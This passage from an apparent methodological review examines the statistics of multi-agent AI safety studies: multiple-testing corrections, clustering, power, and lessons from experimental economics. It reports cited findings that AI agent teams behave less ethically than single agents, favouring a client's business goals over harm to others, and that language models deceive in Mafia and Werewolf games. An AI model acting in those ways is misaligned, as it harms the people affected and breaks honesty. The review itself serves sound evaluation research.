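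Luettgau and colleagues say that these models need no adjustment for multiple comparisons, because a single model estimates all the parameters. This is reasonable if the shared distribution describes the true effects well, since partial pooling then reduces the exaggeration in the most extreme estimates. But partial pooling does not keep the chance of at least one false positive below 5%, so researchers who have promised to control the family-wise error rate still need another method.

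With few games, the results also depend heavily on the prior for $\sigma$. Several of the paper's examples use one that favors values around 0.1 or less. The data there included thousands of answers, enough to overrule it, and the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet still ranged from 47% on coding to 84% on reasoning. With ten yes-or-no games per model and a harm rate near 50%, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.63. If $\sigma$ were 0.1, each model would keep only

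$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.63^2} \approx 2\%$$

of its distance from the average, and almost all differences between models would disappear. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior to check that it makes sense. In a small experiment, researchers should also report how much the results change under other reasonable priors.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with resampling of whole clusters on an agent benchmark. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is an advantage, but it does not show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

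The HiBayES paper suggests treating two models as performing equally if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one, which would be dangerous in safety work. Suppose one model causes harm in one of three games and another in 15 of 30. With uniform priors, their intervals are roughly 7% to 81% and 33% to 67%, so they would count as equivalent even though the first model's harm rate is almost unknown. Choosing an equivalence margin in advance avoids this.

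### What a correction costs when games are few

With few games, a Bonferroni correction can put the cut-off below the smallest p-value that a permutation test can give. The last column of this table uses the normal approximation, and a t-test needs slightly more games:

| Tests in the family | Bonferroni cut-off | Fewest games per arm that can reach it | Games per arm to detect 1 standard deviation with 80% power |
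|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 5 | 25 |
| 15 | 0.0033 | 6 | 29 |
| 30 | 0.0017 | 7 | 32 |
| 697 | 0.00007 | 9 | 47 |

With the 30 tests of the running example, six games per arm cannot produce a significant result. Even complete separation gives a p-value of 2/924, or 0.0022, which is above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0017. Seven games per arm can give a p-value as low as 0.0006. Holm's procedure does not help, because its first cut-off is the same. If the researchers pair the games by seed, they need at least 11 pairs.

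With seven games per arm, a significant result is possible but unlikely, because the arms still have to separate completely or almost completely. Correcting for 30 tests doubles the number of games needed to detect an effect of one standard deviation with 80% power, from about 16 per arm to about 32. With the ten games per arm of the running example, the correction lowers the power to detect such an effect from 61% to 18%. Going from 30 tests to 697 raises the number of games needed by only about half.

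A resampling correction can lower the minimum number of games. The researchers could use it for the six outcomes within each model and apply Bonferroni only to the five models. In the best case, where the outcomes rank the games in the same order, complete separation with five games per arm gives a corrected p-value of $5\times0.0079$, or about 0.04.

Switching to a t-test also removes the lower limit on the p-value, but the test relies on the far tails of the distribution, and a few games are not enough to check whether the normal assumption holds there. With five games per arm, the difference between arms has to exceed about 4.6 standard errors to be significant after correcting for 30 tests, compared with 2.3 for a single test.

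### Complete separation in a governance simulation

*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, March 2026) describes a simulation that ran into this limit. A language model, Llama 3.3, proposes campaigns to make a network of 80 simulated agents more cooperative. A formula, not a language model, sets each agent's probability of cooperating. An unconstrained regime picks the most effective campaign, even if it relies on fear or misleading claims. A second regime filters out such campaigns. The third, full governance, also penalizes manipulation and reduces the agents' exposure.

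De Curtò and de Zarzà ran each regime with five seeds and compared every pair of regimes on five outcomes, for 15 tests in total. On autonomy, integrity, fairness and a combined ethical score, every governed run did better than every unconstrained run. Each of these four comparisons had a p-value of 0.0079, the smallest possible with five runs per regime. A Bonferroni correction for 15 tests raises that to 0.12, so no result could have passed. The researchers could have calculated this before running the simulation.

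They point instead to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the arms. It ranged from 4.9 to 10.7 for these four comparisons, which they describe as "overwhelming practical effects". But a large *d* can also mean that the runs hardly vary. On a scale from 0 to 1, average autonomy was 0.989 with governance and 0.892 without it. This difference of about 0.1 gives a *d* of 10.7 only because the seeds gave nearly identical results. The simulation also calculates autonomy directly from exposure, which governance reduces by design. The values of *d* are good evidence that the regimes differ in this simulation, but they don't show that the difference matters in practice.

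Effect sizes are even less convincing for the comparison between full governance and filtering alone. The combined score differed by one standard deviation, which is conventionally a large effect, but the uncorrected p-value was 0.22. With five runs per arm and no real effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. The data therefore do not support the paper's claim that filtering alone is insufficient.

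A less wasteful correction would have supported the main result. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the cut-off for the fourth-smallest of 15 p-values is 0.0133, so all four comparisons pass. They also survive a resampling correction based on ranks. The four outcomes separate the governed and unconstrained runs in the same two assignments, and the fifth outcome, cooperation, can add at most two more. The corrected p-value is therefore at most 4/252, and multiplying by three for the pairs of regimes gives at most 0.048. (This ignores the fact that the regimes shared seeds, which usually makes the test conservative. A permutation test that used the five pairs could not go below 0.06.)

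The combined score, which multiplies cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness, could also have served as the only primary outcome. Governance scores 0.737 on it, compared with 0.650 for the unconstrained regime. This difference depends heavily on the weights, because governance has lower cooperation. If cooperation counted twice in the product, the two regimes would be almost equal.

### 697 tests with five games each

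Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, tested language models one at a time on arcade-style video games. Nine models played five levels of each of six games, with five runs per level. Six of the models also played with a record of their recent moves in the prompt. Li and colleagues ran 697 Fisher's exact tests comparing pairs of models on individual levels, and none was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

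They explain that even five wins against none gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.008, which the correction raises above 1. This is the Bonferroni calculation ($697\times0.0079$ is 5.5), under which no comparison could be significant. A Benjamini–Hochberg adjusted p-value cannot exceed 1, and whether a comparison passes depends on how many others are equally strong. The cut-off for the $i$-th smallest p-value is $0.05\,i/697$, which first reaches 0.0079 at $i=111$. Significance was therefore possible under Benjamini–Hochberg, but only if at least 111 comparisons showed complete separation.

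Li and colleagues also use an effect size, Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions. They list pairs of models with an *h* of at least 2.5 and call the gaps "practically meaningful". Five wins against none gives 3.14, the highest possible value, but *h* doesn't measure how uncertain the two rates are. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two models gives a 95% interval of about 39 to 100 percentage points for the difference. This would be strong evidence of a difference if the comparison had been chosen in advance, but Li and colleagues selected these pairs from 697 because they were extreme. Widening the interval to account for all 697 comparisons gives about −7 to 100 percentage points.

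The better solution is to run fewer tests, each on more data. Each model played 25 runs of every game, and Li and colleagues also report intervals for these combined results. In Zelda, Gemini 3 Flash won 19 of 25 runs and Llama 3.2 90B won none. A permutation test can reassign runs between the two models within each level, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. The two-sided p-value is below 0.0000001 regardless of how the 19 wins were spread over the five levels. Even after a Bonferroni correction for all 216 combinations of game and model pair, it is only about 0.00001. The combined results therefore establish a difference between these models on these five levels, and are much better evidence than a large *h* from five runs.

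Splitting the data so finely also led to a doubtful claim of no effect. Li and colleagues tested whether a record of recent moves changed the win rate, again level by level, and found no significant difference in 55 comparisons. They conclude that apparent differences are noise and that the models struggle with spatial reasoning rather than memory. But Llama 3.2 90B won 13 of 25 runs of Aliens with the record and none without it. The same test within levels gives a p-value of at most 0.00006, or 0.002 after correcting for all 36 combinations of model and game. The record clearly made a difference in at least this case, and the level-by-level analysis missed it.

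## How experimental economics handles grouped data

Economists have run experiments on interacting people for decades and still disagree about what counts as one observation. In a typical laboratory session, perhaps two dozen students sit at computers in one room, hear the same instructions and play a game for money, usually over many rounds. Economists hold several sessions on different days and usually give everyone in a session the same treatment (their word for an arm).

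The number of independent units in a session depends on who meets whom. Suppose 24 people play in groups of four for 20 rounds and make 480 decisions. With fixed matching, the same four people stay together, so the session contains six groups that never meet. With random rematching, the groups change every round. Someone who plays aggressively in round 1 affects three others, who carry that experience into their next groups, and the influence can reach all 24 people by round 3. Researchers can limit this spread by dividing the participants into matching groups, say two of 12 people, and reshuffling only within them.

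| How the 24 people meet | Units with no contact between them |
|---|---|
| Fixed groups of four | 6 |
| Random rematching within two matching groups | 2 |
| Random rematching across the whole session | 1 |

Many economists therefore count a fixed group, a matching group or a whole session as one observation. A fixed group corresponds to a single game between AI agents.

Random rematching makes each round resemble an encounter between strangers, and it works best in large sessions. Kim (2022), in *Clustering standard errors at the "session" level*, considers participants who play ten rounds in pairs. Each has a 28% chance of never meeting the same partner twice in a session of 40, but only a 2% chance in a session of 16. For a given number of participants, however, larger sessions mean fewer sessions, and so fewer independent units.

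Turnpike matching guarantees that nobody meets the same partner twice. Participants form two lines, and one line moves along by one place each round. A participant's influence on a partner passes only to people further back in the participant's own line, so it never reaches anyone the participant has yet to meet. Nobody can therefore gain by teaching a partner to cooperate or by building a reputation.

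### Static and dynamic session effects

Fréchette (2006), in *Session Effects in the Laboratory*, observes that session effects had come to influence how economists design and analyze experiments, although nobody had clearly defined them. He defines them as correlation within a session that remains after accounting for the known causes. In his example, each bidder in an auction receives a randomly drawn value for the object. Bids will be high in a session that happens to draw high values, but the analyst can remove this difference by subtracting each bidder's value from the bid.

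A static session effect is present from the start, as when a question during the instructions changes how everyone in the room understands the game. A dynamic session effect develops during play, as when bidders see how far below their values others bid and adjust their own bidding to be more like it.

Economists usually deal with static and dynamic session effects either by reducing each session to its average or by having people play the game only once. Playing once prevents dynamic effects but not static ones, and it rules out studying how people behave after they have learned the game.

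Matching schemes don't solve the problem either. Turnpike matching removes the incentive to influence future partners, but people can still imitate each other. Fréchette points out that someone who cannot work out a good strategy may recognize it when another player uses it. The strategy can then spread through the session under fixed, random or turnpike matching. Fixed matching does keep it within the group if people see only their own group's results.

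His main objection to session averages is that they lose power, since with 15 people and ten rounds, averaging turns 150 records into one. This overstates the loss, because the average still uses all 150 records and is as precise as before. The analyst only loses the ability to use variation within sessions to estimate that precision. If there are no session effects, a comparison that would have 80% power with a well-estimated standard error has about 65% with four session averages per treatment.

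Fréchette also objects that averages discard information about the spread within sessions. He imagines two experiments with the same session averages, one in which everyone in a session behaves identically and one in which individual behavior varies enormously. A test on the averages gives the same p-value for both, although he thinks the first deserves more confidence. It does only if there are no session effects. If sessions within a treatment differ while everyone inside each session behaves identically, the data show the strongest possible session effect, and the averages contain all the independent information.

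In making this argument, he says that a rank-sum test on session averages would reject with at least three sessions per treatment. The rank-sum test orders all the averages and checks whether one treatment has unusually high ranks. It is a permutation test on ranks, so with three sessions per treatment, even complete separation gives the exact two-sided p-value of 0.10 calculated earlier. The remark is correct for a one-sided test, where the p-value is exactly 0.05. It is also correct for a normal approximation to the two-sided test, which gives

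$$z = \frac{4.5}{\sqrt{3\cdot 3\cdot 7/12}} \approx 1.964, \qquad p \approx 0.0495$$

An economist who relies on this approximation can report a significant result that the exact test could never produce.

### How the methods perform in simulations

Fréchette compared the methods on simulated auctions with four sessions per treatment, 16 bidders per session and 30 rounds. He ran 1,000 simulations for each pattern of correlation. Where static session effects were present, they were modest, with a variance of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for lasting differences between bidders and 1 for random variation between bids. The table gives the percentage of false positives when the treatment had no effect:

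| Correlation in the simulated data | No clustering | Clustered by participant | Clustered by session | Rank-sum test on session averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Differences between bidders | 48 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Same, plus dynamic effects | 60 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Same, plus static effects | 78 | 43 | 9 | 7 |
| All three | 83 | 52 | 8 | 7 |

Clustering by participant accounts for the similarity of one person's bids but fails badly when whole sessions differ. Giving every session its own intercept does not help. With static session effects and differences between bidders, a regression with session intercepts still produced 50% false positives, because it tests whether these eight particular sessions differ by treatment, which they nearly always do by chance. The distinction between fixed and random scenarios applies to sessions in the same way.

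The rank-sum test's 6% to 8% must come from an approximation, because an exact test with four sessions per treatment would give at most 2.9%. Fréchette concludes that a regression with standard errors clustered by session performs about as well as session averages and is more flexible, so economists need not use only averages. The published version, *Session-effects in the laboratory* (2012), also describes the standard solutions as sometimes inadequate.

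Two other results deserve less weight. In the simulations with both static and dynamic effects, session clustering and session averages missed a real treatment effect 85% to 89% of the time, compared with 0% with static effects alone. Imitation cannot explain this increase, because under the paper's equations it leaves the long-run treatment effect unchanged and increases the differences between sessions by only a third.

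The simulation of playing once is also doubtful. It gave 33% to 34% false positives even without session effects, whereas a valid test should give 5%. The likely reason is that the test used raw bids. The four bidders in an auction receive similar values, so their raw bids have an ICC of almost 0.9, which alone would produce about 30% false positives. Subtracting the values from the bids, as Fréchette's own definition of session effects requires, would remove this correlation.

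### The dispute over the level of clustering

Kim examined all 322 papers with laboratory data in the journal *Experimental Economics* from March 2010 to March 2020. Of the 124 that mention clustered standard errors, 40 cluster by participant and 34 by session, so the field has no settled convention.

Kim argues that economists should usually cluster by participant when people repeat the same kind of decision. Researchers deliberately make one person's choices correlated by repeating the task, and they rematch people at random to try to keep different people's choices unrelated. On this view, researchers should address differences between sessions by randomizing the order of sessions and keeping conditions uniform.

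An invented data set shows how clustering standard errors by session can mislead. Each treatment has two sessions of six people, who choose a number from 1 to 50 in each of ten rounds. The average choices in the two treatments differ by 2.6. The standard error of this difference is 4.1 when clustered by participant but only 0.6 when clustered by session, because the two sessions in each treatment have similar averages. Clustering by session therefore makes the difference look highly significant.

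However, two sessions per treatment are too few for this method. A t-test on the four session averages gives a p-value of about 0.07, and a permutation test cannot give one below 0.33. Kim adds that the pattern is the same with 40 such sessions. But if the averages of 40 separate sessions varied so little, people in the same session would be negatively correlated, and the small standard error would be correct.

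Kim's simulations are more informative. They have 18 people per session, no treatment effect and no static session effects. People mostly repeat their previous choice but may also react to what their last group did. These are the percentages of false positives:

| Reaction to the last group | Sessions per treatment | Clustered by participant | Clustered by session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate it | 4 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
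| Ignore it | 4 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Do the opposite | 4 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| Imitate it | 8 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Ignore it | 8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Do the opposite | 8 | 1.0 | 6.3 |

With four sessions per treatment, clustering by session gives nearly twice the intended 5% of false positives. The likely cause is the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, which is too small for so few sessions. Eight session averages leave six degrees of freedom, for which the correct cut-off is 2.45, and a t-statistic with six degrees of freedom exceeds 1.96 in either direction in 9.8% of cases. A larger cut-off or more sessions solves this problem. Neither helps with clustering by participant when people imitate each other, which still gives 13% false positives even with twice as many sessions.

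Kim's appeal to the researchers' intentions is also weak, because people can imitate each other whether or not the researchers planned it. Randomizing the order of sessions prevents bias, since each treatment is equally likely to get the unusual sessions. But with four sessions per treatment, one treatment can easily get more of them by chance, and the standard error has to reflect that. Kim's simulations leave this out by assuming no static effects. Fréchette's simulations include them, and clustering by participant then gives a false positive rate of at least 43%.

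Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that researchers should cluster standard errors if they sampled whole clusters from a larger population of clusters, or if they assigned the treatment to whole clusters. If they did neither, clustering can make the standard error far too large. Correlation in the data is not enough by itself to decide whether to cluster, they argue.

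Their example is a population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by one unit in half the clusters and lowers it by one unit in the rest, so the average effect is zero. The researchers draw about 100,000 people at random from the whole population and assign the treatment person by person. The clustered standard error is about 0.1, but the estimate varies by less than a tenth of that from sample to sample. Every cluster is in the sample and contains both treated and untreated people, so there is no uncertainty about which clusters the researchers studied or treated.

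Kim cites related work by the same economists to support choosing the clustering level based on the experimental design. But when each session receives one treatment, their rule favors clustering by session, because researchers assigned treatments to sessions. If researchers instead randomize fixed groups to treatments within every session, the group is the natural level for clustering. In experiments with AI agents, the rule supports clustering by game when researchers assign whole games to treatment arms.

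### A current experiment with 99 groups

*Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis, 2026) uses data from 396 students in 14 sessions. The students played in 99 fixed groups of three "citizens" and one "judge" for 12 to 15 rounds. Citizens could contribute to a common project and offer the judge a bribe, and the judge could accept bribes and punish citizens. Afterwards, the students all rated how widespread corruption is in the country.

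Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis tested whether these ratings match how people behaved in the game. They first averaged each person's behavior over the rounds, which reduced several thousand records to one per person. This left 394 records, without the two citizens who sat out every round, as one version of the game allowed. Among citizens, they found no relationship between ratings and behavior. Judges who accepted more bribes and punished more tended to see more corruption in the country (p = 0.016 for the two measures together). The difference between the roles was also significant (p = 0.029). For that comparison they clustered by fixed group, because the citizens and the judge in a group share the same history.

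Fixed matching makes this choice reasonable because dynamic effects cannot spread between groups. Groups in the same session could still share a static effect. As a check, the researchers gave each session its own intercept, which removes any difference between sessions in the overall level of the ratings.

The same clustering would be harder to defend for a comparison of the experiment's four conditions, because the researchers assigned these to whole sessions. The conditions varied what citizens could learn about others and whether they could withdraw. Two sessions had full information and four served as the control. An exact permutation test comparing these two conditions by session has only 15 possible assignments, so its p-value cannot fall below 0.067, even though the six sessions contain 39 groups.

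Correct clustering also does not protect against choices made after seeing the data. Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis say they did not preregister this analysis or decide in advance how to compare the two roles. Their main comparison measures behavior in standard deviations, and they report weaker evidence for a difference in the original units.

### Economists' record on power

Experimental economists have thought hard about independence, but their record on power is poor. Woods (2020), in *Improving Ex-ante Power Analysis With Quantal Response Simulations*, cites Zhang and Ortmann's finding that only one of 95 papers published in *Experimental Economics* from 2010 to 2012 mentioned statistical power. Zhang and Ortmann also reported median power of 25% in experiments with the dictator game, where one person decides how to split money with a passive recipient. In *Exploring the Meaning of Significance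 in Experimental Economics* (2013), they warn that economists pay attention to false positives and typically ignore false negatives. Another review that Woods cites found median power of 18% across many areas of empirical economics.

Later reviews found similar problems. *Sample size calculation in economic experiments* (Gruener, 2019) found that such calculations were rare in five journals from 2000 to 2018, though they became slightly more common, partly because of field experiments. *Power(ful) Guidelines for Experimental Economists* (Vasilaky and Brock, 2020) states that researchers either do not perform power analyses or do not report them. *The Power of Experiments* (Asanov, Bühren and Zacharodimou, 2024) counted independent observations in experiments from three journals. It found that the median experiment had too few and was therefore underpowered, and that there were signs of bias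 in the reporting of highly significant results.

Economic theory often predicts the direction of an effect better than its size, which makes power hard to calculate. Woods shows how much this matters by simulating people who usually, but not always, choose the better-paying options. The best choice is 4 in one treatment and 6 in the other, so theory predicts a difference of 2. With 15 people per treatment and a 1% significance level, power ranges from 3.5% to 97%, depending on how quickly the payoff falls on either side of the best choice. If mistakes toward the middle reduce the payoff only slightly, choices in the two treatments become similar.

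Openness about planned analyses has improved more clearly. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* that the number of papers with a preregistered experiment in 19 leading journals rose from seven in 2017 to 190 in 2023. Of the 519 researchers they surveyed, 86% had preregistered at least one study, though preregistering an experiment does not ensure that it is large enough. Researchers also adjust for multiple testing more often than they used to.

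### What transfers to AI agents

Much of the economists' difficulty comes from having to pay participants. In the corruption experiment, participants earned about 15 euros as citizens and 18 as judges, so each group of four cost about 63 euros in payments alone. Games between AI agents are often much cheaper and need no laboratory, so researchers can start every game separately. A hundred games then give a hundred groups that have never been in contact, so researchers don't need rematching or turnpike schemes.

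Fréchette says the statistically ideal experiment would have no feedback about other people's behavior, many rounds and many small sessions. He concedes that removing feedback may stop people from learning the game. With AI agents, researchers can avoid this conflict by letting an agent practice, saving its memory and starting a new game from that point. Each game needs its own practice, because if ten team games start from the same saved memory, whatever the agents happened to learn becomes a static effect that all ten games share.

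Erasing memory also makes it easier to test the same agent in both arms. List and colleagues explain that testing the same person in both arms removes lasting differences between individuals, but the first treatment can change how that person responds to the second. Researchers therefore vary the order of the treatments, which only partly solves the problem. An agent whose memory has been erased can't remember the first treatment, provided that the researchers also clear any notes, files or databases it wrote to.

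AI safety researchers can also replay a game from the middle. Suppose they save a game after round 5 and continue it ten times with a safety reminder and ten times without. This gives a precise estimate of the reminder's effect at that point in that game. But the 20 continuations share their first five rounds, so they count as only one pair for a claim about games in general. To support the general claim, researchers should branch from many separately started games and treat each game as one pair.

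Branching also allows a direct test of imitation. To detect dynamic effects in an auction, Fréchette checks whether the behavior of a bidder's group in one round predicts that bidder's next bid. This check works only if the analyst knows which part of the group's behavior matters. With AI agents, researchers can change one message, keep the rest of the history the same, and see whether the other agents follow the changed message.

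Researchers can just as easily add an arm without interaction, as Zheng et al. and Fadel et al. did in the experiments described earlier. This removes dynamic effects but not static ones, such as those from a shared random number or a software fault.

The largest difference from human experiments is that copies of a model share weights. The 99 groups in the corruption study contain 396 different people, so adding groups also adds people, but 99 games played by copies of one model still involve only one model. Under the rule of Abadie and colleagues, each tested model counts as one cluster from a larger population when the claim is about models in general.

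Changes in model versions create another kind of static session effect. A developer may update a model, or the software around it, without changing its name, so games run on the same day can resemble each other more than games run a month apart. Suppose deception rates vary between test dates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If researchers run all team games on one date and all baseline games on another, this variation alone gives the difference between arms a standard error of about 7 points, however many games they run. Running both arms on every date removes this error if an update affects them equally. If it affects them differently, researchers should treat test dates like scenarios and use several of them to support a claim about versions they didn't test.

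## How published multi-agent safety studies analyse their data

Most papers that introduce AI benchmarks do not check whether the differences they report could be due to chance. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The seven multi-agent studies compared here do better on average, but they are not a representative sample. They are recent and publish enough detail for outsiders to check their numbers, so they are probably more careful than most.

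In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks. In ten of these, the agents act as consultants and write a proposal for a client whose request invites misconduct, such as a bank that wants to earn more from poor borrowers. The other two are earlier versions of the sepsis and news-recommendation tasks that Srinivasan and colleagues later used.

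In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different users but share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each user has a separate agent.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,080 games of Werewolf, a variant of Mafia, played by nine copies of one DeepSeek model. In some arms, a separate program estimated each player's probable role from the game's events and showed the agents its estimates.

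| Study | Unit of analysis | Games per cell | Scenarios | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Game, apparently | 15 per consulting scenario, 50 per software task | 12 | Regression p-values, no correction |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Game | About 30 (software), 150 (consulting) | 12 | Welch intervals, correction for five tests only |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Game | Usually 20 per scenario, up to 100 | 77 | 95% intervals for the scenarios tested |
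| Gao and colleagues | Game | 80 to 200 | 1 | Paired test for the main comparison, no correction across smaller arms |
| Kao and colleagues | Transcript | 35 and 28 games, cut into 111 and 87 transcripts | 1 | None |
| Casey and colleagues | Game | 49 per model | 1 | Wilson intervals |
| Yang and Shi | Combination of model and service domain | 150 (50 tasks, three times each) | 150 tasks in three domains | Interval for the main slope, power simulated beforehand |

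### Games as the unit

Six of the seven studies treat whole games or larger units as the observations in their main results. The error that inflates significance most, counting agents or messages as independent observations, is therefore not this group's main weakness.

The Mafia study by Kao and colleagues pooled several transcripts of each game to estimate detection rates of 52% for AI agents and 59% for people. It reports no significance test or confidence interval. If transcripts from the same game were independent, the 95% interval for the difference (people minus AI agents) would run from about −8 to 20 percentage points. If they always led to the same verdict, it would run from −18 to 31. Either way, the data are compatible with AI agents being easier to detect than people.

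Part of the difference also comes from game size rather than deception. The AI games always had ten players, while the human games averaged 9.5, so random guessing finds a mafia player slightly more often in the human games (40.3% compared with 37.8%). That accounts for 2.5 of the 6.3 percentage points.

Using only the first day's transcripts gives one observation per game. On that day, the detector was right in 11 of 35 AI games and 13 of 28 human games, a difference with a p-value of about 0.3. Kao and colleagues describe the result as consistent regardless of the day, but on day 4 the detector was right more often in AI games (7 of 9) than in human games (5 of 8). Detecting a true difference of 6 points with 80% power would take about 960 games per arm, so this evidence does not support the claim that language models deceive better than people.

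Paliskara and colleagues use the right unit of analysis and state that their intervals apply only to the scenarios tested. In two of their four environments, they calculate the intervals by resampling games within each scenario, which is consistent with that restriction. In the other two, they pool the games from all scenarios into one sample. Pooling makes the intervals a little too wide for the tested scenarios and much too narrow for similar, untested ones.

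In the personal assistant environment, agents place a group order or booking in which one user makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 honored the request in 44% of roughly 2,400 games. Pooling the games as if they were independent gives an interval of about ±2 percentage points. If half the variance lies between the 25 scenarios, however, the games carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval for the rate across similar scenarios is about ±14 points.

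The main comparison still holds. The coordinator honored the request 88% of the time, a 44-point advantage. Even if this advantage varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 40 points, its standard error over 25 scenarios would be only 8 points.

### Hundreds of uncorrected comparisons

Srinivasan and colleagues tested twelve ways to make teams safer: a group chat, three kinds of peer review, safety-focused versions of those three, three ways of assigning responsibility for safety, a written safety specification, and that specification combined with a designated safety lead. They compared each with a single agent for five models on two software tasks, using both the average and the 10th percentile of the safety scores, which makes 240 comparisons. Adding the unmodified team, four more strongly worded variants and the business scores brings the total to as many as 680.

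The charts mark each difference significant at the 5% level, and the paper describes no correction for multiple comparisons. If no arrangement differed from a single agent, about 12 of the 240 comparisons would be significant by chance.

The largest gap remains significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons. With Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 points lower than a single agent on the sepsis task. The standard deviation of a score between 0 and 100 can hardly exceed 50 points, so with about 30 games per arm, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points. Even in this worst case, the p-value is about 0.00002, below the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00007 for 680 tests.

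Smaller gaps are harder to establish individually. Srinivasan and colleagues report overall standard deviations of about 27 points on the sepsis task and 18 on the news task. With 30 games per arm, a gap would have to exceed roughly 28 points on the sepsis task or 18 on the news task to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 240 tests. The sepsis gaps for Opus 4.7 (36 points) and Opus 4.6 (35 points) exceed this threshold. The other two sepsis gaps (1 and 5 points) and all five news gaps (3 to 17 points) fall below it.

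Mythos Preview's 3-point gap on the news task has an interval of roughly −6 to 13 points. The next-smallest gap is 12 points, and the difference between these two gaps is about 1.3 standard errors. The data therefore don't establish that Mythos Preview has the smallest gap on this task, but they show that its gap is far below 59 points.

Shen and colleagues report 18 regression coefficients for two versions of Claude Opus. The main ones, which show that Opus 4.1 teams score lower on ethics and higher on business goals, all have p-values below 0.001 and remain significant after correction for 18 tests. For OpenAI's models, they graded the ten consulting scenarios separately and point to differences in two, with p-values of 0.01 and 0.03. Neither difference remains significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction for ten tests.

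Gao and colleagues say they did not correct across their smaller arms, which they call exploratory. Their main result would still be significant after correction. They played each of 200 seeds twice, once with the role estimates and once without. The villagers' side, which tries to find the werewolves, won 39.0% of games with the estimates and 20.5% without. It won only with the estimates on 58 seeds and only without them on 21 (p ≈ 0.00005). Correcting for all 28 possible pairs of the eight arms would raise the p-value to about 0.001.

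The published counts also show that pairing by seed hardly helped. The two results for each seed have a correlation of only 0.10, so pairing reduces the standard error from 4.5 to 4.2 points. Games that start from the same seed evidently diverge quickly.

Gao and colleagues make a more doubtful inference in their abstract. The villagers' side won 31.3% of games when only the werewolves saw the estimates and 25.3% when only the villagers' side did, which they take as evidence against the simple explanation that the estimates help whoever receives them. But with 150 games per arm, the difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error of 5.2 points and a p-value of about 0.25.

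Another arm gives a sense of how large chance differences can be. Gao and colleagues repeated the main treatment with more games running at the same time, to check whether heavy system load affected play. The villagers' side won 30.0% of these 100 games, 9 points lower than in the original arm. This difference is larger than the one Gao and colleagues interpret, even though both arms used the same treatment. No calls to the model failed under the heavier load, but the load check is inconclusive because the interval for the effect on the win rate runs from about −20 to 2 points.

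One secondary result is stronger than the paper's own test suggests. The witch, a player on the villagers' side, can poison someone once per game. Gao and colleagues compare the share of poisonings that hit the wrong side, 22 of 29 without the estimates and 4 of 11 with them, and report a p-value of 0.03. This compares only games in which the witch used the poison, and the estimates affected that choice. Counting all games avoids this problem. Wrong poisonings occurred in 22 of 200 games without the estimates and 4 of 200 with them (p < 0.001), while there were seven correct poisonings in each arm. The researchers selected this error from several they tracked, so the result still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

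### When success means no difference

In *Aligning AI Teams*, a significant difference usually means that a safety measure failed to bring the team up to the level of a single agent. Correcting for the paper's 240 comparisons would leave fewer significant differences and so make the measures look better. The claim that a measure restores single-agent behavior therefore needs an equivalence test.

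Srinivasan and colleagues instead check whether a team's score falls within a reference band. They ran one single agent with the normal prompt and another with a prompt that stresses safety, and the band stretches from the lower end of the lower 95% interval to the upper end of the higher one. Including the second agent is sensible, since some of the team measures also mention safety. But running fewer single-agent games widens the intervals and therefore the band, which makes it easier for a team's score to fall within it.

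On the sepsis task, the Opus 4.7 team with both the safety document and the safety lead was about 7 points below the normal single agent, with a 90% interval from about 18 points below to 5 points above. The test set contains 28 septic patients, so the data are consistent with the improved team still missing five more of them than a single agent does.

There is much stronger evidence that combining the safety lead and the safety document improves on an unmodified team. The combination raised the safety score for all five models on both tasks. If the ten results were independent and the combination had no effect, the probability of all ten going in the same direction would be 0.002, or about 0.02 after correcting for the choice among twelve measures. The combination also scored higher than the document alone in all ten cases, but higher than the lead alone in only seven, so the data don't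 clearly show that a team with a safety lead needs the document as well.

Shen and colleagues report that the gap between single agents and teams on the news task, which was 14 points for Opus 4.1, persisted at its full size for the newer Opus 4.5. They base this on an estimated change of almost exactly zero. If scores varied about as much as in the later study, that estimate has an interval of about ±10 points, so the gap could have shrunk to 4 points or grown to 24.

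Their finding of no consistent gap for OpenAI's models has the same weakness. With 15 games per arm in each scenario, a test has 80% power only for differences of more than one standard deviation. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, which left little room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-mini often failed to send correctly formatted emails to its teammates.

### The worst games

Srinivasan and colleagues report the 10th percentile as well as the average score, which makes sense because averages can hide rare disasters. The 10th percentile is the score that the worst tenth of games fall below, so with 30 games it depends on about three of them.

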